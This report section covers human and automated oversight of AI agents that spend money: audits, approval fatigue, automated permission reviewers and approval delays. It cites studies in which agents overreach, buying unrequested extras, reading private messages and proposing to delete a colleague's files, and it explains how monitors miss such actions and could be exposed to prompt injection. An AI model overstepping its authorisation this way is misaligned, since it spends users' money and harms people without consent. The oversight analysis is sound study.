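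Becker showed that, if offenders are indifferent to risk, society can save money by catching few of them and fining those few heavily, because inspectors have to be paid while a fine only moves money from one party to another. But he also pointed out that people who like taking risks respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty, and he cited studies of seven US felonies which suggested that offenders are like this. He added that judges and juries may be reluctant to convict when the penalty is very severe.

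An AI agent doesn't fit this model because it keeps no gains and pays no fines. The penalty falls on the deployer, which runs the agent, or on the provider that built it. Either may respond by writing better instructions, setting tighter limits or retraining the agent. Unless one of them does, the agent will keep making payments as before, however large the fine.

A company could use Becker's reasoning in its contract with a provider. If it checks 5% of payments and charges the provider 20 times the loss on each wrong payment it finds, the provider will on average pay the full loss. If it checked only 1%, it would have to charge 100 times the loss, and few providers would sign. Deterrence can also work on sellers, who gain from false bills and can learn which buyers check.

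Correcting mistakes after an audit is probably more effective for software than for people. The same setup produces all of an agent's payments, so a reviewer can discover a flaw in it from any of the bad payments it causes, and one corrected instruction applies to every later purchase. An accounts department with 50 employees may need to persuade each of them separately to change.

### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

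There is unusually good experimental evidence that audits deter people. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages in East and Central Java that were about to build roads with money from a national programme. A typical village received about $8,800. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of projects. Olken randomly chose subdistricts containing 283 of the villages and told those villages before construction began that an audit was certain. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a public meeting.

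Olken needed a measure of theft that didn't depend on the villages' accounts or on the auditors. Engineers dug ten core samples from each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had actually cost, and compared that with what the village reported spending. Four test roads were used to allow for materials normally lost during construction.

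In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of reported road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages certain of an audit. This 8.5-percentage-point drop narrowly missed statistical significance, but a broader measure that included culverts and retaining walls showed a clearer drop of 9.1 points. One alternative calculation put the reduction in missing road spending at only 4.8 points, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

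The improvement seems to have come from the threat of an audit. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that were also audited during construction did no better than those that had only been warned.

The audits produced little proof of theft. Auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or missing receipts. Olken gives this as one reason why nearly a fifth of the money still went missing even where an audit was certain. The hiring of relatives, which the auditors didn't examine, also increased. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in the others, compared with an average of 30% across all households surveyed. Olken cautiously interprets this as one form of corruption replacing another.

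Even so, the audits appear to have been worth the money. Each cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that a chance of being audited between 4% and 100% might be better value, because the cost rises steadily with the number of audits but the deterrent effect may not. The experiment didn't test any chance in between.

The main result doesn't apply to AI agents, because village officials feared public shame and losing elections. The effect was strongest where the village head would soon face re-election. The result may apply in part to the people who deploy agents, if a bad audit would lose them money or damage their reputation.

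The finding about paperwork probably applies fully to AI agents. An audit that compares an agent's log with its receipts will mostly find missing receipts. The equivalent of Olken's core samples is to check the goods themselves, or to ask the traveller whether the hotel was near the beach. The hiring of relatives is also a warning to developers that if they retrain an agent only on the errors an audit measures, other errors may persist or increase.

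Olken also tried inviting hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, apparently because workers had a stake in their own pay. By the same logic, a parent has more reason to check their own card statement closely than an employee has to check a shared company budget.

### How long an error runs before someone looks

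The final audits in Indonesia took place in September 2004, ten or eleven months after construction began. That delay did little harm to deterrence, since the officials knew all along that auditors would come. An agent that makes the same mistake in every similar purchase will repeat it for as long as nobody looks. The loss is roughly

payments per hour × share wrong × loss per wrong payment × hours until someone stops it.

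Suppose a company's agent buys data around the clock, making 40 payments an hour at $25 each. After a software update, 10% of the payments are wrong, so four payments are wrong each hour, wasting $100. The table shows the average result under five ways of checking, assuming that the reviewer recognises every wrong payment and that the company then stops the agent at once.

| Way of checking | Payments reviewed per day | Average time to detection | Average loss |
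|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5%, reviewed immediately | 48 | 5 hours | $500 |
| All payments, once a day | 960 | 12 hours | $1,200 |
| Random 1%, reviewed immediately | about 10 | 25 hours | $2,500 |
| All payments, once a week | 960 | 84 hours | $8,400 |
| All payments, once every 30 days | 960 | 360 hours | $36,000 |

The periodic reviews find an error after half the interval on average, because it can start at any point between two reviews. With a random 1% sample, the reviewer finds it after 100 wrong payments on average, which takes 25 hours at four an hour. Reviewing about ten payments a day promptly therefore costs the company less than reviewing all 6,720 at the end of each week. However, one time in 20, the 1% sample will miss the first 299 wrong payments, and the loss will reach about $7,500. The full weekly review also finds one-off errors that a small sample would almost certainly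 miss, a benefit these figures leave out.

Software can also monitor total spending. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises deployers to set alerts on audit data. If the agent mistakenly made four extra payments an hour for data it already had, hourly spending would rise from $1,000 to $1,100, and an alert set at 5% above normal would go off within the first hour or so. It would also give false alarms if normal spending varied that much. If the agent instead bought the wrong data at the usual price, the total would stay the same and only a review of individual payments would find the error.

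Someone then has to explain the increase. GAO/CIGIE give the example of an organisation whose interest expense is $95 million when the auditor expected $80 million. They reject the explanation "we borrowed more money this year and interest rates are higher" because it accounts for the direction of the change but not its size. A manager who attributes the agent's extra $100 an hour to a busy week should likewise be able to show enough extra work to account for the full $100 an hour.

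Detecting a problem limits the loss only if somebody acts on the alert. If an agent is wasting $100 an hour and an alert sent at 6 p.m. on Friday isn't read until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent can waste another $6,300 in those 63 hours. A company that has nobody to read alerts at weekends could have the software suspend the agent's spending automatically, but a false alert could then block good payments.

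## How well people review requests for approval

A request for approval protects the principal's money only if somebody reads it. An agent that asks before every purchase may send dozens of requests a day, nearly all harmless, and the reviewer learns that the answer is almost always yes. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as these requests accumulate. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which ask before running commands on a developer's computer, but one recent experiment included purchases.

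### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve its commands one at a time. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on its individual and team plans to "auto mode", in which a separate model judges each action in place of the user.

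A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of a single permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

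Anthropic adds that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused only 6 commands that the reviewer allowed.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the automated reviewer stopped alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught, but only 5% of those it missed. A company may therefore gain very little by adding a tired employee as a second check after an automated one.

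The drop from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall result. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tired. Unless the swap came at random moments, part of the drop could reflect testers who click quickly and so reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue within the session can't be the main reason they missed so many.

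The percentages probably don't apply to payments. The testers weren't working on their own projects and lost nothing by approving, whereas a parent approving a $5,000 trip has good reason to read the request. A price and a seller's name are also easier to understand than a line of code. But the swapped command was clearly dangerous to anyone who read it, while a flight for the wrong weekend is harder to spot. Anthropic ran the test and also sells the product that did so well in it. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automated review is better than constant requests for confirmation, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands. He asks for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

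### How users treat prompts and plans

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. They may still be reading the prompts, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they are willing to refuse when a request requires thought. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

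Users' efforts to avoid prompts are stronger evidence of fatigue. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had used the mode that turns off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off. Similarly, if a company requires approval for every small payment, a manager could raise the approval threshold until the requests stop.

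*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user enough to judge the action (some reports had both problems). People mostly post such reports when something has gone wrong, so these figures don't measure how often review fails. The reports do show that asking less often won't help much if the remaining requests still don't give users enough information to judge them.

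### Approving purchases during a simulated day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested requests closer to those a shopping agent would make. In the study, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software each supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, and two of them spent money, $12 on travel insurance and $25 on an airport lounge pass.

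Yan compared three designs. In the first, 34 participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a model had judged the actions in advance. It let eight go ahead and passed ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the 44 participants in this group. In the third, the remaining 35 participants wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

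The standing rules gave the least protection, even though people set them calmly and in advance. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

The participants had mostly put off the decision, setting 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", including 31 of the 35 rules on spending. In total, the 35 participants faced 245 cases of overreach. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 through, and the other 199 led to requests for approval. They approved 133 of those requests, which accounted for most of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead.

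This group also approved every kind of overreach more readily than the other two did.

| Overreach | Approval of each action | Automated review, then the user | Standing rules, when set to "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
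| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

These approvals account for the whole gap. If the rule-writers had refused each kind of request as often as the people who reviewed every action, their design would have blocked about 61% of overreach, compared with 60% for reviewing every action. Yan's experiment can't show why the rule-writers said yes more often. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Fatigue is unlikely to be the reason, because they answered about 11 requests on average, while the people who reviewed every action answered 18.

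Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. A traveller who sees an offer of $12 insurance may decide that they want it, and nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport. But Yan had asked the participants beforehand what such an assistant should do. Participants had answered "never" to examples matching 56 of the later requests, and they still approved 24 of those requests.

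The categories were also too broad to decide much in advance. A "never" rule on spending would have stopped the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport. None of the assigned tasks required reading private information, so a "never" rule there would have blocked two kinds of overreach without getting in the way of any task, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. People didn't know what tasks would come up, so it was reasonable not to rule things out, but an "ask" rule protects them only if they answer the request well. A rule such as "never buy extras I didn't request" might have been easier to commit to.

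The setting was artificial in that nobody spent their own money, and a session lasted about 11 minutes, too short to learn much about fatigue. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but excluding them widens the gap slightly, to 25 points.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If attention runs out, a company that sends more payments for approval could end up catching fewer of the wrong ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, sets this out in a simple model. Let ℓ be the number of requests a reviewer has handled so far. The chance that they judge the next one correctly is

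r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before they start to tire. After that, reliability falls by s with each request until it reaches its minimum, r_min. Turan sets s to 0.02 and r_min to 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, is 60% reliable by the 45th, and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

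Turan applied this formula to 125 coding actions that a model had scored for risk. Actions above a chosen score go to the reviewer and the rest go ahead without review. The best cut-off lies between the extremes, because a high one lets dangerous actions go ahead without review and a low one sends the reviewer so many actions that they become too tired to notice the dangerous ones.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
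|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result comes from the formula, not from observing real reviewers, and Turan says the shape of the curve is "assumed, not fit to people". The assumption that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes looks far too generous given the 17% that Anthropic's testers caught early in their sessions. The best shares also depend on the 125 actions, 83 of which a person should approve or block. A far smaller proportion of an agent's payments is likely to need a person's decision, so the best share for payments would probably be much lower.

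Before a company cuts the number of requests it sends to a reviewer, it needs to know how well its risk score picks out wrong payments. Suppose an agent proposes 100 payments in a day, four of them wrong, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. If the reviewer sees all 100 in random order, their average reliability is about 56%, so they catch 2.2 of the four on average. If they see only the 30 payments the score rates riskiest, and three of the wrong ones are among them, the reviewer has barely tired by the end and catches nearly all three. But if the 30 include only two of the wrong payments, the reviewer can catch at most two, and seeing all 100 would have been slightly better.

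### Fewer decisions, and approval of plans

One way to save reviewers' attention is to ask for approval only at a few well-chosen points. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people monitor agents and repair their mistakes during tasks with many steps. They used a model to place the confirmation points by weighing the time each check takes against the work the user would have to redo if an error went unnoticed. Participants finished 13.5% sooner with these checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred the intermediate checks. The study doesn't show that a few checks catch as many errors as approving every step, because it didn't make that comparison.

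An agent can also batch small actions for approval. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them together and keeps or rejects them. On 112 routine tasks, users had to respond less often than with the usual prompts, and the success rate was the same. A parent's shopping agent could similarly fill a cart during the week and ask for one approval on Friday. The parent would see that the agent had picked two similar coats, which they might miss in separate requests on Monday and Thursday. This only works for purchases that can wait, and people may review a batch of 80 items no more carefully than 80 separate prompts.

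Approving a plan goes further, because the user decides before the agent has done the work. Some coding agents already ask for this kind of approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, describes one system that replaces step-by-step prompts with a single decision on an abstract plan.

People can also misjudge an agent's plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with an agent on six everyday tasks, including flight bookings and credit card payments. When people could edit the plan and step in while the agent carried it out, they fixed some poor plans and errors. But they also trusted plausible plans that were wrong, and in some tasks their changes made the plan worse. In Wagman's family trip example, a plan to "book flights, then a hotel near the beach" would have looked fine.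 The wrong weekend and the 40-minute journey would appear only once the agent had chosen a flight and hotel, so the parent would still need to see the finished order.

### Prompts that state the consequence

Reviewers can also make better decisions if the request describes what will happen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a normal approval prompt would not reveal the problem.

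In one study, 80 volunteers reviewed requests for approval drawn from email, shared documents and procurement. Each volunteer used one of four designs and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
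| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Hossain and colleagues estimate that adding the statement of consequences to the plain log improved decisions by 7.9 percentage points, but this gain is uncertain because their interval runs from a 3.8-point decline to a 19.7-point improvement. Reviewers also took about twice as long to reach better decisions as they did with the short description, which matters when a reviewer has a hundred requests to answer.

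The experiment didn't test the effect of habit, because half the requests were bad, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay alert. Wrong payments are normally much rarer, and people who read a statement carefully the first 12 times may stop noticing it by the two-hundredth.

Even so, this improvement is easy to make for payments. A request to "pay $5 to DataShop" would hide a duplicate payment like those in Chen and colleagues' tests. A request that says "this is the second payment for the file you bought on Tuesday" would make the duplicate obvious. The payment system should produce this statement from its own records, because an agent that no longer has a record of the earlier purchase won't mention it.

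### Rotation, breaks and planted errors

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend rotating reviewers between tasks, sharing long sessions among several people, and enforcing breaks. They argue that overseeing AI systems gradually weakens the skills that oversight needs, so they also want reviewers to do the underlying work themselves from time to time. For example, a buyer who hasn't compared hotel prices for a year may no longer notice that $240 is too much. Their position paper doesn't test these measures.

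In Turan's model, sharing the work among reviewers greatly raises the catch rate. If each reviewer has a capacity of 25 requests, one reviewer handling 100 would catch about 56% of errors, while four handling 25 each would catch them all. Anthropic's figures suggest a much smaller benefit. If rotation kept every reviewer as alert as the testers were early in their sessions, the catch rate would rise from about 5% to about 17%. Rotation is also impossible with only one reviewer, as in a family where one parent manages the card.

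Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers notice them. Anthropic's experiment did much the same with its swapped prompt. A finance department could insert an order that nobody requested, with the payment disabled, into one employee's queue each week. If the employee approves it, they may need a break or fewer requests. Over time, the company could also use the results to estimate its own catch rate, which it needs to compare the costs of approval and audit. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse it to judge performance.

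### Automated review in place of a person

An automated reviewer's attention doesn't lapse, and it can check every payment far faster than a person could. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. A fast filter picks out suspicious actions, and the reviewer then reasons about those in more detail and decides whether to block them.

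This version blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A payment reviewer could make the same mistake by treating "sort out the hotel" as consent to a non-refundable booking.

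*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found far higher miss rates in an independent test of three products. The products' reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have allowed. Claude Code's reviewer had the lowest rate, missing 13 of 24. In one task, the user asked the agent to clean up old files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved the deletion.

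The two sets of results are compatible because the tests used different errors. Anthropic's swapped commands were clearly dangerous. Of the 143 actions in the test by Yang and colleagues, 132 broke a limit that was not in the request or in anything the agent had read. Once the researchers added the missing limits to the requests, the reviewers missed 8% to 26% of these actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no actions outside them. Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not consistently help.

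An automated reviewer is therefore likely to stop a payment to an obvious fraud, but it can't enforce a preference that nobody stated. It has no basis for rejecting a hotel 40 minutes from the beach unless the parent has mentioned the beach. If the parent has, the reviewer can judge whether a hotel is "close to the beach", which the fixed code in AP2 can't. That requires reading the hotel's page, which exposes the reviewer to prompt injection. Claude Code's reviewer avoids this risk by not reading what the agent finds online, but a reviewer with the same restriction couldn't check the hotel's location. For this reason, an automated reviewer works better in addition to a fixed spending limit than as a replacement for one.

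Designers also have to decide what happens to a suspicious payment. In Yan's experiment, the model flagged all seven kinds of overreach but then asked the user, who approved 46% of them. Blocking everything it flagged would have prevented every overreach, but also the ride to the airport. In auto mode, Claude Code blocks a suspicious action and the agent looks for another way to do the task. It goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Similarly, if a shopping agent were blocked from booking a non-refundable room, it could look for a refundable one and ask the user only if it found none.

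Some of the other evidence for automated review is weaker than it appears. Among coding sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts on its models succeeded in auto mode. Even without the reviewer, the same models resisted more than 99.9% of attempts, so the test provides little evidence of how much the reviewer helps.

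Anthropic describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. For small, routine payments, an automated reviewer should be compared with a person who has stopped reading the requests. A company can afford to have somebody read the contract for a $50,000 order.

### Who takes responsibility

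A person who approves a payment also takes responsibility for it, which an automated reviewer can't do. Their approval gives the seller evidence of consent, and the company has somebody who can explain the decision and face the consequences. This responsibility may also make people more careful than the testers who approved dangerous commands, who had nothing to lose.

People can take responsibility for a request they haven't read. If an employee has to answer 200 requests a day, recording their name on each approval helps the company identify whom to blame for a wrong payment but does little to prevent the loss. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a reviewer needs the expertise to judge the work, shouldn't benefit from approving it, and shouldn't have productivity targets that reward speed. An employee whose bonus depends on clearing the queue fails the last condition, even if they are experienced.

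A company can also make someone responsible for an agent's payments without asking them to approve each one. A finance manager might set the agent's budget, choose which sellers it can buy from, decide which automated reviewer to use, and answer for the results. The manager would then approve only the most important payments, such as a large order from a new supplier, and would have time to read those requests.

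## What waiting for approval costs

Even a manager who reads every request carefully delays the good payments along with the bad ones. How long a payment waits depends on whether software or a person checks it, when that person is available, and how many other requests are in the queue.

### From milliseconds to days

Approval by software adds very little delay. The payment company Checkout.com takes 380 milliseconds on average to authorize a payment (Albera, 2024, *What happens in 380 ms?*). A company that issues cards to its agents can also use its own software to approve or decline each charge, within a deadline of 2 seconds at Stripe (*Issuing real-time authorizations*) or 4 seconds at Increase (*Real-time decisions*).

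Nobody can read a request that fast. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues typically needed about 16 seconds for even a short description. A person therefore has to approve the payment before the agent submits the card, or the software has to decline the charge and let the agent try again after someone approves it.

Companies usually take days to approve a purchase. The median time from a request to a purchase order for services is one day in APQC's *Cycle time in days to issue a purchase order for services*, which sampled 1,145 companies. Procurify's *2026 Mid-Market Procurement Benchmark Report* (2026) gives medians from 41 hours at Procurify's small customers to 66 hours at its largest. Vertice's *Procurement approval times by function* (2026) gives an average of 7.7 days for approval of software purchases in the third quarter of 2026. The three figures cover different steps,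 and both Procurify and Vertice sell products meant to speed up purchasing.

Most of this time is probably spent waiting, since a simple request takes seconds or minutes to read. Most requests are also approved. The median rejection rate among Procurify's customers was between 3.6% and 5.5%, depending on company size, and Procurify attributes most rejections to missing information. Some employees may hold back bad requests because they know someone will check, but nearly all the requests they do submit wait for an approval they eventually get.

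A reviewer's working hours matter more for agents than for employees. If an agent works around the clock and its reviewer works from 9 to 5, Monday to Friday, a request sent at a random time waits an average of about 15 hours before the reviewer is at their desk. A request sent at 5 p.m. on Friday waits 64 hours.

### When requests queue for one reviewer

In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at an average rate λ and a single reviewer can handle them at an average rate μ. The average time from request to decision, including the review itself, is

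1/(μ − λ).

For a reviewer who can handle 20 requests an hour, each review takes three minutes on average, and the formula gives these times:

| Requests arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes |

The model assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones), and that the reviewer takes requests in order without breaks. If every review took exactly three minutes, the one-hour time in the bottom row would fall to about 32 minutes. If agents sent their requests in bursts, the time would be longer.

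When a reviewer is near full capacity, a small cut in requests shortens the wait considerably. Going from 19 requests an hour to 15, a cut of about a fifth, reduces the wait by four-fifths. The formula stops working at 20 requests an hour because the queue keeps growing. If 25 requests arrive every hour, about 40 are still waiting after eight hours, and the reviewer may also be paying less attention by then.

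The US Department of Homeland Security had a queue of this kind after its secretary, Kristi Noem, began in June 2025 to require her personal approval for every grant or contract above $100,000. Democratic staff on the Senate Homeland Security Committee analysed an internal tracker of 1,062 spending requests at FEMA, the department's disaster agency. By 8 September Noem had approved about 13% of them, which is fewer than two a day, while roughly 12 new requests arrived each day. Approvals took three weeks on average, but that figure leaves out the requests that were still waiting, so the true delay was probably longer.

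A DHS spokesperson denied that there were systemic delays or any evidence of a three-week average, The Fiscal Times reported in *Noem's Spending Reviews Have Delayed Disaster Aid* (2026). The department had earlier claimed that Noem's reviews saved about $50 million a day, but it counted savings from the day she took office, before the $100,000 rule existed. When her successor withdrew the rule on 1 April 2026, about $2.2 billion in disaster funds was awaiting approval, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DHS boss rescinds restrictive $100,000 approval process* (2026).

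### What a late approval can lose

A price may rise or a room may sell out before somebody approves the payment. Suppose a fare has a 1% chance each hour of rising by $60. A six-minute wait costs about 6 cents on average, a 15-hour wait about $8 and a 60-hour wait about $27. If concert tickets sell out in ten minutes, an agent that waits an hour for approval can't buy them at all.

A price change can also make the approval useless, because an AP2 signature on a finished order doesn't cover a new price and the agent has to ask again.

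Delays add up when one step depends on another. In Wagman's family trip example, the agent needs the flight dates before it books a hotel, and the hotel's location before it books a hire car. If the parent takes four hours to answer each request, three approvals in a row take 12 hours. After the Texas floods of July 2025, the Senate Homeland Security Committee minority staff blamed a late call-centre contract for unanswered calls from survivors. The staff cited reporting that FEMA answered only 15,000 of 55,000 calls over five days, which DHS denied.

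People may also stop giving an agent tasks they would have to supervise. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes starting a coding agent at 10 p.m. and finding three finished pieces of work in the morning. If the agent had needed approval at 10:15, it would have waited until the engineer woke up. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with automated review than under the previous default.

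Anthropic also reports that users of automated review on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code into a project. These users chose to turn it on, so they may already have been more productive or had work that suited it better. The figure also doesn't measure the value of the pull requests, none of which were purchases. It suggests that frequent approval reduces output, but a company can't use it to estimate how much a shopping agent would gain from needing approval less often.

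### The $1 limit on US government cards

In 2025 the US government moved many of its card purchases from review afterwards to almost total control in advance. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the SmartPay programme, which gives federal employees cards for supplies, travel and vehicle costs. The programme handled $39.4 billion in fiscal 2025, at an average of $480 per transaction, according to GSA's *Statistics and Reports*. A purchase card replaces much of the paperwork of ordinary procurement with a review after the purchase, as PaymentsJournal explains.

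That February, GSA (2025) set a $1 limit on all its cardholders' accounts and asked the leaders of 15 other agencies to reduce their card limits. An executive order of 26 February froze employees' cards across the executive branch for 30 days. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Cost Efficiency Initiative* (2025), exempted disaster relief and other critical services, and excluded law enforcement officers, the uniformed services and two border and immigration agencies.

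The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative associated with Elon Musk, had counted 298,903 cards that agencies had deactivated or limited to $1 by late March. Only 35,493 were purchase cards, and the rest were travel cards.

An agency that needed another exception had to arrange it through its head and its DOGE contacts, according to GSA's *Guidance on the Charge Card Freeze* (2025). It also had to report exceptions to GSA, every Friday at first and later monthly. The freeze formally ended on 28 March, but GSA told agencies to keep reducing cards to the minimum they needed. Exceptions could be scarce. In Undark's *Federal Science Hamstrung by DOGE's Credit Card Spending Limit* (2025), a reprinted WIRED report, a National Park Service employee claimed that only four purchase cards with a limit above $1 were available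 for a region covering parks in six western states and several other places.

The same report describes delays to cheap but essential supplies. Food and Drug Administration laboratories had usually received liquid nitrogen for their freezers on the day they asked for it, but now waited about a week. A vaccine researcher couldn't get antibodies, and some of the laboratory's mice and rats grew too old for the experiments. A forensics laboratory couldn't pay to ship evidence back to investigators, which held up its cases.

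Other agencies had similar trouble. Social Security staff couldn't create shipping labels, and another federal employee couldn't pay a $619 monthly cloud computing bill, according to press reports collected in *Elon Musk's DOGE slapped a $1 limit on government credit cards* (Ivanova, 2025). For *DOGE's $1 spending card limit touches everything*, Natanson, Davies and Lamothe (2025) spoke to more than two dozen affected employees. Three forensic genealogists told them that contractors who help identify soldiers killed in combat had been told to pause. Fortune (2025) reported that such genealogy services got an exception.

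Most of these accounts come from anonymous employees, who had reason to speak up when something went wrong, so they don't show what share of purchases the limit delayed. GSA objected that the early coverage lacked context. It called the $1 limit a common way to reduce risk and pointed to its review process for urgent purchases.

The claimed savings are also hard to assess. GSA promised in its statement to save "every single dollar" but gave no total. In its updates, DOGE gave the number of cards cancelled, about 523,000 by the end of May, as NTD's *DOGE Says Credit Card Cancellation Program Being Expanded to More Agencies* (2025) reported. DOGE said it was targeting unused or unneeded cards. Cancelling an unused card delays no purchases and keeps a thief from using it, but saves little money.

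Total card spending fell only slightly, from roughly $40 billion in the previous fiscal year to $39.4 billion. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the limit, because the total includes exempt agencies and some employees probably postponed purchases. Paying by card saves the government about $70 per transaction in administration, according to a GAO estimate cited by PaymentsJournal. Sending a $480 purchase through ordinary procurement because of the limit would therefore add about 15% to its cost, not counting any spoiled samples.

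An agent with a $1 spending limit will need approval for a $5 data file as well as a $50,000 order, and the small purchases will fill the queue.

### Ways to shorten the wait

The most direct way to shorten the wait is to send the reviewer fewer requests. Vorwerck describes a prototype that a Nuro engineer built before Claude Code had automated review, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent the rest to a person. In the queueing example, the same 90% cut, from 19 requests an hour to 1.9, would reduce the average time to a decision from an hour to just over three minutes. The remaining requests would probably be harder, but even if each took ten minutes to review, the average time to a decision would be only about 15 minutes.

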